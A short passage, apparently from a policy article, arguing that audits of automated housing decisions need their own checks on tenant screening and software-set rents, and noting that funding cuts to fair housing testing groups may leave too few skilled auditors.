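| Renters never see an advert | The comparison of actual and eligible audiences | Targets for disability and familial status |

Auditors also need separate checks for housing, comparing tenant records with court files and the rents set by software with neighbouring rents. A single law could still cover both hiring and housing if it set common rules for independence, disclosure and statistics, and gave each field its own list of harms.

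Fair housing groups are well placed to design the missing tests because they already train paired testers and know which excuses landlords use. But DREDF reports that 62 of the groups that supplied data for 2025 had their funding disrupted, and 15 of those reduced or stopped their testing. Lo's audit shows that the computing can cost less than $60, so people who know what to ask may be scarcer than computing power.
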